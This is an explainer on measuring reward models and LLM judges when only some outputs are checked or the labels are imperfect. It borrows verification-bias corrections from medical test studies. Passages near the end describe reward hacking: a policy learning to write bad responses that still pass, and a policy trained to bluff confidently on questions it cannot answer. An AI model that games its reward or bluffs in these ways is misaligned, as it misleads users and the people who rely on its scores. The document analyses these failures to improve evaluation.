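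The appendicitis study probably has this problem as well. Its sensitivity and specificity imply that appendicitis was nearly as common among the operated children without the pain as among those with it. The Begg-Greenes correction would assume the same rate among the children without the pain who never had surgery, and the pain would still look almost useless. More likely, surgeons operated on children without this pain only when other signs pointed strongly to appendicitis.

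A study can also depart from random checking in milder ways. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* used the Begg-Greenes method on 290 injured children. The researchers followed all 85 children that a screening test rated at risk, but only the first 92 of the 205 it rated low-risk. Their correction is sound if children who enrolled early resembled those who enrolled later, which is plausible, but random selection would have made this assumption unnecessary.

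De Groot and colleagues also recommend multiple imputation, which uses everything recorded about a patient and similar patients to fill in several plausible values for a missing diagnosis, then combines the results. It can account for reasons besides the test result that a diagnosis is missing, but only if someone recorded them. A labelling team can therefore make later corrections easier by recording why it selected each item for review.

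*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who act on information that the data don't contain. Without further assumptions, the data may then support only a range of possible values. In the reward model example, sensitivity could range from 46%, if all 450 unchecked fails are good, to 96%, if all are bad.

Weighting also fails when some kinds of case have no chance of being checked, because there are no checked cases of those kinds to weight. A model trained on the remaining labels has to extrapolate to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this situation is common, because people who find a case very easy to judge may never collect the outcome that would show whether they were right.

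### X-rays for some patients and follow-up for others

Researchers can give patients a cheaper or safer check instead of leaving them out. Differential verification bias arises when the index test result affects which of two reference standards a patient receives, and the two standards would sometimes give different answers.

Kohn and colleagues illustrate this with the elbow test. The study included 958 adults, and all 647 who could not fully straighten the arm had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, and the investigators followed up the other 253 to see whether they had further trouble. X-rays showed a fracture in 3.5% of the 58, while follow-up found a problem in 1.2% of the 253.

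Kohn and colleagues estimate that, if the 58 were effectively a random sample, about six of the patients whose follow-up was uneventful also had a fracture. The test would then have missed 11 fractures instead of five, and the chance that an adult who can straighten the arm has no fracture would fall from 98.4% to 96.5%. De Groot and colleagues reanalysed a larger group from the same study, including 181 patients who could straighten the arm but had an X-ray anyway, and also found that this chance fell below the desired 97%.

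The bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity when a condition can resolve by itself. Suppose a patient has a small fracture that will heal without trouble. If the patient can't straighten the arm, an X-ray shows the fracture and the test is counted as correct. If the same patient can straighten it, follow-up finds nothing and the test is again counted as correct.

A disease that becomes detectable only during follow-up has the opposite effect. If a patient with such a disease tests positive, an immediate check finds nothing, and the result counts as a false positive. If the same patient tests negative, follow-up continues until the disease appears, and the result counts as a false negative. The test is counted as wrong either way, so its sensitivity and specificity both look too low.

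Code review could overstate or understate a reward model's accuracy, depending on which programs get the stricter check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a bug that tests reveal but human readers overlook, and the model passes 60 of these programs and fails 40. If people read the programs it passed and run tests on the ones it failed, all 100 verdicts count as correct, which overstates its accuracy by six points. If they run tests on the programs it passed and only read the ones it failed, all 100 count as errors, which understates its accuracy by four points. Developers who test only suspicious outputs and read the rest would therefore tend to overestimate their model's accuracy.

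The less strict check can be the more relevant one. De Groot and colleagues note that a laboratory can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have recovered without surgery. Follow-up is arguably more useful because it shows whether the patient needed treatment. They recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each reference standard. Developers can likewise report accuracy separately for labels from tests and labels from readers, though each figure then describes only the cases that received that check.

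### How large the effects are in published studies

*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. It estimated how much this ratio differed between studies with a given flaw and studies of the same test without that flaw.

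| Design | Studies with the flaw | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 |

A relative odds ratio of 1.6 would make a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% look as if both were about 83.5%. But the interval includes both no effect and an increase to about 87%. It also includes the twofold increase in the odds ratio that an earlier study by Lijmer and colleagues found for differential verification.

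Partial verification can distort accuracy estimates even though its average effect on the odds ratio is small. Rutjes and colleagues point out that leaving negatives unchecked raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity, which can leave the odds ratio unchanged. In the reward model example, the odds ratio is 9.3 in both the full set and the checked responses, although the measured specificity is wrong by 52 points.

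Rutjes and colleagues caution that a design flaw's effect can vary by situation, and they found that the effect of differential verification differed moderately to greatly between meta-analyses. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) later found consistent evidence that both kinds of verification bias affect results. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity. The review counted studies that reported an effect, so it is better evidence that these biases occur than of how large they are.

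Developers can't use any of these averages to adjust an AI evaluation, because the size of the bias depends on how many outputs go unchecked and how those outputs differ from the checked ones. Developers can measure both for their own system.

### When the model's own score decides the check

The medical result applies most directly when a model's score determines which of its outputs people check. Many AI teams also check only some outputs, but for other reasons. The table applies the medical reasoning to common practices, and its entries are inferences except where a study below measured the effect.

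| Practice | What decides the check | Does verification bias follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged or high-scoring outputs | The model's score | Yes |
| Adjudicating disputed outputs | Disagreement among annotators | Only if the model's verdict counts as one of the votes |
| Collecting feedback on responses shown to users | Whatever selects the response | Yes, if the model selects it |
| Rewarding only tasks with an automatic check | The type of task | No, but accuracy may differ on other tasks |
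| Routing items to human or AI labellers | A score, or features of the item | Yes, if the score comes from the model under test |
| Escalating items to experts | An annotator's suspicion | Not from the score, but another selection bias may arise |

Checking only flagged outputs cannot reveal misses, which are outputs the model should have flagged but didn't. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited both flagged and unflagged LinkedIn records that a Qwen language model had labeled, with careful human reading as the reference standard. An initial audit of 350 records gave an estimate of 22 misses for every false positive. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval, 58% to 99%) in a later statistical analysis that used the labels.

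When only disputed outputs get a stricter check, bias in the labels can depend on whether the judge being evaluated helped select those outputs. In OSReward, disagreements between annotators determined which runs went to senior reviewers, and the AI judges under test had no part in that choice. In MDHJudgments, an LLM judge's objections could send a section to adjudication, so the labels could be biased for evaluating that judge but not for evaluating an unrelated one.

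### Feedback on the responses that users see

If a chat service generates several responses and shows only the one its reward model scores highest, user ratings can reveal how often the chosen responses are good, but not whether a rejected response was better. Similarly, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains that developers often have to evaluate a new decision system with data that the existing system produced. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

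A developer could reduce the problem by showing a randomly chosen response in, for example, 5% of conversations. Ratings from those conversations would cover responses that the reward model normally screens out. If the service records the probability of showing each response, the developer can also weight ratings from the other conversations where a different response could have been shown.

Users also choose whether to leave a rating, which causes a different error. Suppose 60% of responses are good, and users rate 2% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. Only a third of the rated responses are then good. If a user's decision to rate depends only on whether the response is good, the rated responses still include a representative sample of good responses and a representative sample of bad ones. The reward model's measured sensitivity and specificity are therefore correct, but its predictive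 values are wrong. The reverse happens when the model's score determines which responses are checked.

### Tasks that have an automatic check

A developer who trains only on mathematics and code has no verified labels for condolence letters. Whether an output is checked depends on the type of task, so the medical bias does not follow. A reward model's sensitivity on checked mathematics problems can be a fair estimate of its sensitivity on similar problems. It may be a poor guide to other tasks, but that problem comes from the change of setting, as when a blood test is used on a different group of patients.

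The distinction no longer holds if some outputs can go unchecked. For example, a developer might exclude programs that time out or answers that a parser can't read. If the reward model tends to mark those outputs as failing, excluding them will bias its measured accuracy, even though every task had a check.

Developers can also use two automatic checks in sequence. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) labels solutions to reasoning problems by string-matching the final answer, then sends mismatches and unclear cases to a language model. The matcher's result determines whether the language model also checks a solution. This would bias an evaluation of the matcher, but not necessarily an evaluation of a separate reward model whose score doesn't affect which solutions get the second check.

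*Beyond Scalars* reports an audit of 100 random solutions that the language model had labelled, which found more than 95% agreement with human labels. The audit could not reveal wrong answers that the matcher had accepted, because those never reached the language model. Rule-based matchers seldom accept wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the omission may matter little there. It would matter more for software tests, which accept wrong programs more often.

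### Routing easy cases to AI and hard ones to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model's scores to decide which preference pairs people should label. A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by margin, which is the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. A large positive margin means the reward model's scores strongly support the label.

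The method keeps the AI label for pairs with large positive margins and sends many pairs with small or negative margins to people. If the reward model strongly contradicts a label, the method can reverse the label without human review. It then trains a new reward model on the revised labels and repeats the process. On two datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

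Xu and colleagues compared their labels with existing human labels for the whole dataset, so this result doesn't depend on the reward model's routing. A developer without such human labels might test the reward model on the revised labels instead. This could overstate its accuracy, as in discrepancy analysis, because people seldom review pairs on which the reward model and the AI label strongly agree. Pairs whose labels were reversed to match the reward model would raise its measured accuracy further.

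As a safeguard, the method has people check a sample of the pairs on which the reward model is most confident. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 50 pairs in a dataset of 50,000. This check would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but if 2% of the confident labels were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Measuring the error rate would require a larger random sample, which the developer could also use to test the reward model.

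Not all routing uses a reward model's score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave priority to pairs whose attributes marked them as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't determine the preference. Discarding those pairs can leave out difficult cases, as can dropping disputed pairs. But if the attributes were assigned without the reward model, its score doesn't determine which pairs are checked, so the usual rise in sensitivity and fall in specificity need not occur.

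### When only suspicious cases reach an expert

Even when escalation to experts doesn't depend on the model's score, a model trained on the resulting labels can learn the wrong pattern. Suppose 1,000 polished answers include 100 with factual errors, and 1,000 clumsy answers include 300. Annotators send all the clumsy answers to experts, but they send a polished answer only if something in it seems wrong, which happens for 80 of the 100 with errors and 45 of the 900 without.

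| Answers | Share with errors, all answers | Share with errors, seen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 10% | 64% |
| Clumsy | 30% | 30% |

A reward model trained only on the experts' labels would learn that polish is a sign of error, although polished answers are a third as likely as unpolished ones to contain an error. Weighting by polish alone can't correct this, because annotators relied on unrecorded knowledge. Sending experts a random sample of the polished answers would reveal their true error rate.

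Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar pattern in medicine. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training labels came from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. Each label recorded whether the patient then had a procedure to restore blood flow. Doctors usually have another reason, such as worrying symptoms, to examine a patient whose ECG looks normal. Among the examined patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease.

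The models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the testing. Among those who did not, their AUC for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days was only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance. The two figures concern different outcomes, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it compares several models on the same untested patients. Models trained to detect conditions that are usually visible on an ECG had an AUC of about 0.7, while one trained to detect unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Schubert and colleagues conclude that a model should learn targets that its inputs can reveal, and that researchers should evaluate it on the people doctors will use it for.

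For reward models, this suggests taking particular care with errors that are not apparent from the text of a response, such as a false claim that only a specialist would recognise. If responses reach experts only after someone becomes suspicious, the model may learn to associate such errors with whatever else those responses have in common. No study cited here measures this effect in a reward model.

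### Why old checks stop representing a new policy

Even a correctly weighted check can go out of date as training changes the policy. Suppose the developer in the first example knows that 80% of passes and 30% of fails are good. After some training, the reward model passes 900 of 1,000 new responses. If the old rates still held, 750 of the 1,000 would be good, up from 550.

But the policy may have learned to produce bad responses that pass. If only 70% of the new passes and 20% of the new fails are good, the true number of good responses is 650, and half of the apparent improvement is false. The earlier sample was random and the developer weighted it correctly, but it came from responses the policy no longer produces. Checking a new random sample of passes and fails would expose the error.

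*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same difficulty. Without labels for the kinds of response the policy now produces, developers can't easily detect that it is exploiting the reward model. The survey suggests measuring how far the policy has moved, or how much the scores from several reward models differ. These methods can indicate when new checks are needed, but reward models that share an error may give similar scores to a bad response.

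Weighting can make some use of old labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during policy training and give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. For a pair of responses A and B to a prompt x, the basic weight is

[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] × [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]

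where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the original responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. The weights change after every policy update, so exact correction would require retraining the reward model each time. The researchers retrained it after every 100,000 training samples instead.

A small language model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two rounds of retraining. A large reward model was used in place of human judges in this experiment. The method also improved results for other models, without any new preference labels.

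It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the weights, because the method also measures the drift penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, so a pair that had become a billion times less likely would count only about 2% less. The experiment therefore supports the whole training procedure more strongly than it supports weighting as a correction.

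Even with exact weights, reweighting works only if some old responses resemble the new ones. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the formula is always defined. But if the original policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a certain kind of response, a dataset of 100,000 pairs will almost certainly contain no example of it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, which addresses the change in inputs more directly. People still have to label some of those responses to check whether the adapted scores are right.

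## Can the errors of an imperfect reference standard be measured and corrected?

Random sampling and weighting deal with which outputs people check, but they don't help when people label an output wrongly. When a reference standard mislabels some cases, the resulting error in a test's measured accuracy is called imperfect reference bias. Researchers can sometimes correct for this bias, but they need to know how often the reference is wrong and whether it is wrong on the same cases as the test.

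### Independent errors and shared errors

A test looks worse than it is if its reference makes mistakes that are independent of the test's own, as in the earlier example of a blinded panel. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for algorithms that read medical images. In the simulation, a language model labels each patient from the written radiology report, and those labels serve as the reference standard.

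Suppose the algorithm is perfect and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The language model finds all 100 but also labels 90 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. The algorithm flags only 100 of the 190 patients labelled ill, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. If 900 of the patients are ill instead, and the language model misses 90 of them but labels every healthy patient correctly, the algorithm's measured specificity falls to 53%.

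False alarms in the labels therefore do more damage than misses when the condition is rare. For the same reason, a developer who tests a safety classifier on rare violations needs labels that seldom mark a harmless response as a violation.

Chavoshi and colleagues generated the two sets of errors independently, which is plausible when one system reads a report and the other reads an image. A reward model and an LLM judge that read the same response are more likely to make errors on the same cases. If 30% of cases are positive, the labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the test has 80% sensitivity and specificity, the test's measured sensitivity is 68% when the errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 62% to 91% depending on how the errors overlap.

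### How a whooping cough test gained 25 points

Kohn and colleagues give a real example of shared errors. Investigators tested 212 patients with severe coughs for whooping cough, using a bacterial culture, a genetic test (PCR) and a blood test for antibodies. They concluded that 27 had the disease, but culture, the traditional reference standard, detected only eight of them.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
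|---|---|---|
| PCR positive | 5 | 5 |
| PCR negative | 3 | 199, of whom 14 had whooping cough |

PCR detected 10 of the 27 true cases, a sensitivity of 37%. Measured against culture, it detected five of eight infections, or 62.5%. Infections that culture detected were apparently easier for PCR to detect too, although an overlap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Measured specificity instead fell, from 100% to 97.5%, because five patients whom PCR correctly identified and culture missed were counted as false positives.

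Even 37% may be too high, because PCR was one of the three tests used to identify the 27 cases. Patients whom all three tests missed aren't counted among them.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

The simplest correction applies to a rate, such as the share of a model's responses that are correct. Suppose that share is θ and an LLM judge grades the responses. The judge accepts correct responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and accepts wrong ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. Its observed pass rate is therefore

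observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge accepts 60% of responses and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the true rate of correct responses is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or 57.1%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 571 would then be correct and 429 wrong, and the judge would accept 514 of the correct ones and 86 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% acceptance rate.

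This judge overstates the rate when fewer than two-thirds of responses are correct and understates it when more are. It also shrinks differences between models to 0.7 of their true size, so a true gain of ten points looks like seven. The 0.7 is the denominator of the formula, which is also the Youden index J.

The same formula can correct a test's measured accuracy if the reference and the test err independently. In the radiology example, the language model labels as ill all 100 flagged patients and 10% of the 900 others. Applying the formula to each group gives an illness rate of 100% among the flagged patients and 0% among the others, which restores the algorithm's perfect score.

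When the tests share errors, the formula can give an impossible answer. Culture detects 8 of 27 cases of whooping cough, a sensitivity of 30%, and has perfect specificity. Half of the PCR-positive patients have a positive culture, so the formula puts the share of them with whooping cough at 0.5 / 0.296, or 169%. An impossible answer shows that an assumption is wrong, but a wrong assumption more often produces a believable number.

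### Why a weak judge needs so many human labels

Developers seldom know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so they estimate them from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues, who applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to LLM judges in November 2025, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

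Here p is the observed rate among n responses that only the judge has graded, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong responses. Grading more responses with the judge reduces only the first term, and a small denominator magnifies all three.

The table applies this formula to an invented case in which half of the responses are correct. The judge grades 1,000 responses, and people label 100 correct and 100 wrong ones for calibration.

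| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Denominator before squaring | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | ±4.8 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | ±6.5 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | ±10.6 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | ±17.7 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | ±37.3 points |

Averaging 200 random human labels without using the judge would give a margin of ±6.9 points. Using the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity barely narrows that margin, and using the weaker judges widens it. Even with unlimited responses to grade, a judge's sensitivity and specificity would both need to reach about 85% before the corrected estimate became more precise than the human labels alone.

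Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models responded better. They used a tenth of the human votes for calibration and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to give more precise estimates than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

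They also suggest a way to reduce the margin without more labels. If the judge makes more mistakes on wrong responses, or passes few responses overall, the calibration set should contain more wrong responses than correct ones. This is easy with an existing labelled collection but harder with new responses, because nobody knows which are wrong until someone has labelled them.

### Prediction-powered inference

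The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures the difference between the judge's average and the human average on a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the whole set. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 responses. People also label a random 200 of them, and on those the judge passes 62% and people pass 57%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is five points too high, so the estimate for the whole set is 55%.

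A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all the other responses − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. The method sets λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero instead of producing a tiny denominator. It works for scores, such as ratings out of ten, as well as yes-or-no labels.

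Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, using two LLM judges and calibrating with a tenth of the votes. The 90% confidence intervals were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

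The calibration samples contained only 41 to 49 human votes. By the usual formula, that many votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have contributed almost nothing. They judged these pairs poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. PPI++ protected the estimate from their errors, but it couldn't gain much precision from such inaccurate judgments.

### When each method is valid

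Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration sample is drawn at random from the responses being evaluated. If it comes from elsewhere, PPI's estimate can be wrong even when the judge behaves identically on both sets.

Suppose the judge again has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and half of the calibration responses are correct. The judge passes 55% of them, five points more than it should. A new model is right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 76% of its responses. PPI subtracts the five points and gives 71%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw 76%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 80%.

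| Method | What must be the same in the calibration set and the new responses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | The share of correct responses may have changed, but the judge's error rates have not |
| PPI and PPI++ | The relation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, including the average gap | People can label a random sample of the responses under evaluation |

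Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. The advantage is limited, because a judge's error rates often change when the model does. For example, a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving the subtle ones that the judge tends to accept.

### One calibration set for two models

With the Rogan-Gladen formula, it seems a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

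| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge scores | Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

With shared calibration, every corrected estimate was worse than the raw scores. In biology, the 95% interval for the first judge ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. Both judges were much less accurate on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. One set of error rates couldn't describe a judge's errors on both models, and dividing by a small J enlarged the mismatch.

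PPI++ got the direction of the lead right in biology but overstated its size by about ten points. Separate calibration with the Rogan-Gladen formula avoided the confident mistake, but its intervals in biology were roughly 100 points wide.

The paper recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason to reject shared calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two practically tied models.

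### What 48 labels per prompt can establish

Error rates can also differ between prompts given to the same models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up messages neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and others confidently insisted that the thing was real. An automatic scorer then labeled each reply by whether it made an unsupported claim.

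The scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of replies to the neutral message and 51.0% of replies to the confident one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates from 48 replies to each message. The scorer caught every unsupported claim in both samples, but its specificity was 96% for neutral messages and 82% for confident ones. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the confident message could have either reduced or increased unsupported claims.

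The interval is so wide because each specificity was estimated from very few replies. The 82% estimate comes from 28 acceptable replies, of which the scorer classified 23 correctly. One more correct classification would have changed the corrected difference from +0.032 to +0.056.

Labelling the comparison directly worked better. A separate LLM rater, which also supplied the calibration labels, graded all 300 matched pairs of replies. Its grades gave a difference of +0.070 (interval +0.021 to +0.118), and a second LLM rater's grades gave +0.107. Pressure therefore probably increased unsupported claims, although there are no human labels to confirm this and both raters could be making the same mistake.

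Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point gap in false positive rates would take about 292 acceptable replies per prompt, roughly ten times as many as the study had. A team can do this calculation before it starts labelling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a framework for deciding how many human labels are needed for a given precision when LLM ratings supplement them. It advises keeping expert ratings as the standard for normative judgements, such as those about safety or mental health.

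### Estimating errors without a trusted reference

All these corrections need some labels that developers can treat as true. Latent class analysis is meant to work without such labels. It treats each case's true condition as a hidden class, such as "ill" or "healthy", and estimates the prevalence and the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree. The Dawid-Skene model does the same for raters.

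Like Dawid-Skene, the usual version assumes independent errors, and the whooping cough data show what can happen when tests share errors. Suppose the investigators had only culture and PCR, and knew that neither gave false positives. Culture found eight cases and PCR found ten, including five that culture also found. If the tests err independently, PCR's sensitivity across all cases equals its detection rate among culture-positive patients, which is five in eight. Its ten positives would then imply 16 cases in total (10 / 0.625).

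The antibody test brought the total to 27 cases. An analysis that assumed independence would therefore have missed 11 cases and overstated the sensitivity of both tests. Checking the model's fit could not have exposed the mistake, because both explanations predict exactly the same results for culture and PCR. They differ only in how many of the 199 patients who tested negative on both were ill.

The same thing can happen with LLM judges. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and two judges from one family always give the same verdict and are right 75% of the time. A third, unrelated judge is right 90% of the time and agrees with the pair on 70% of responses. A latent class model that assumes independence can fit these verdicts perfectly by treating the pair's verdict as the truth. It then estimates that the pair is right 100% of the time and the third judge 70%.

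Analysts can add terms for shared errors to the model, but estimating them requires more information. Three yes-or-no tests provide only enough to estimate the basic model, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the overlap in errors. Adding more judges provides more information, but the analyst still has to decide which judges share errors, and different choices can fit the data about equally well. Trying several plausible assumptions would show how much the results depend on them.

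Kohn and colleagues list latent class analysis as one of several ways to adjust for an imperfect reference, but say the first step is to recognise the imperfection. The antibody test settled the question in the whooping cough study because it measured a different sign of the disease. For reward labels, a small random sample labelled with a better reference may likewise be more useful than another judge.

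### A corrected average leaves the labels wrong

The Rogan-Gladen formula showed that 86 of the 600 accepted responses in the first example were wrong, but not which ones. The count is enough to report a model's accuracy. However, a reward model learns from individual responses, and those 86 are still labeled "correct".

Developers could replace each label with the probability that the response is correct. In this example, 86% of accepted responses and 14% of rejected ones are correct, so the training targets would be 0.86 and 0.14 instead of 1 and 0. The reward model would become less overconfident, but a wrong response that the judge accepted would still have a higher target than a correct one that it rejected.

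A similar correction exists for preference pairs. Suppose annotators reverse a fifth of their labels at random, and 68% of the recorded labels favour response A. The true share favouring A is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 80%, which is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correction raises A's best-fitting reward lead from 0.75 points to 1.39. A noise-corrected loss builds this adjustment into training.

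As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the correction can change how far one answer leads the other but not which one leads. If 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the developer mistakes part of that preference for random noise, the correction increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.4 points to 0.7.

### Correcting a verifier's rewards

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to each reward. If r is the verifier's verdict (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

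(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 10%, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted response and −0.29 for a rejected one. Correct responses pass 90% of the time and wrong ones pass 20% of the time, so their average rewards are 1 and 0. The errors in individual rewards cancel over many responses.

This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's average reward removes the −FPR term and dividing by the spread of rewards removes the denominator. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or estimate what the spread would be without the verifier's errors.

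They tested the method on small language models. For real reward models, they estimated the error rates from about 1,500 labelled maths problems, after deliberately corrupting the answers to half of them. The table gives accuracy on grade-school maths, except for the last row, which gives accuracy on programming problems.

| Model | Source of reward | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
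| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B, on code | 9.0% | 10.5% |

These runs left out the division by the spread and used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction only divided the reward signal by a constant. This has the same effect as weakening the drift penalty and taking larger training steps. Developers might therefore get similar gains by tuning those settings.

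El Mansouri and colleagues added 10% false positives and 20% false negatives to a perfect verifier. Llama-3.2-1B then scored 59.8% without their noise correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% when trained with the perfect verifier. Removing noise can't by itself make training better than it would be without noise. They suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularisation.

Gupta and Joshi describe another method, which needs only the false negative rate. It estimates that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the main verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifier errors, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than an uncorrected rule-based reward.

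The same method failed in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. A likely reason is that these errors occur on particular questions, and an average error rate doesn't show which ones.

### Errors that depend on length or tone

Correcting rewards with a single average error rate can make an exploitable flaw worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 35% of wrong answers with a confident tone and 5% of wrong answers with a hesitant tone. If half of the wrong answers are confident, the judge's average false positive rate is 20%, and the corrected rewards are the same as before.

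| Answer | Average reward without correction | Average reward with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0.05 | −0.21 |

After the correction, wrong answers receive zero reward on average, as they should. But the advantage of sounding confident has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so training more strongly encourages the policy to bluff on questions it can't answer. As the policy bluffs more, the false positive rate rises towards 35%, and the developer's estimate of 20% becomes too low.

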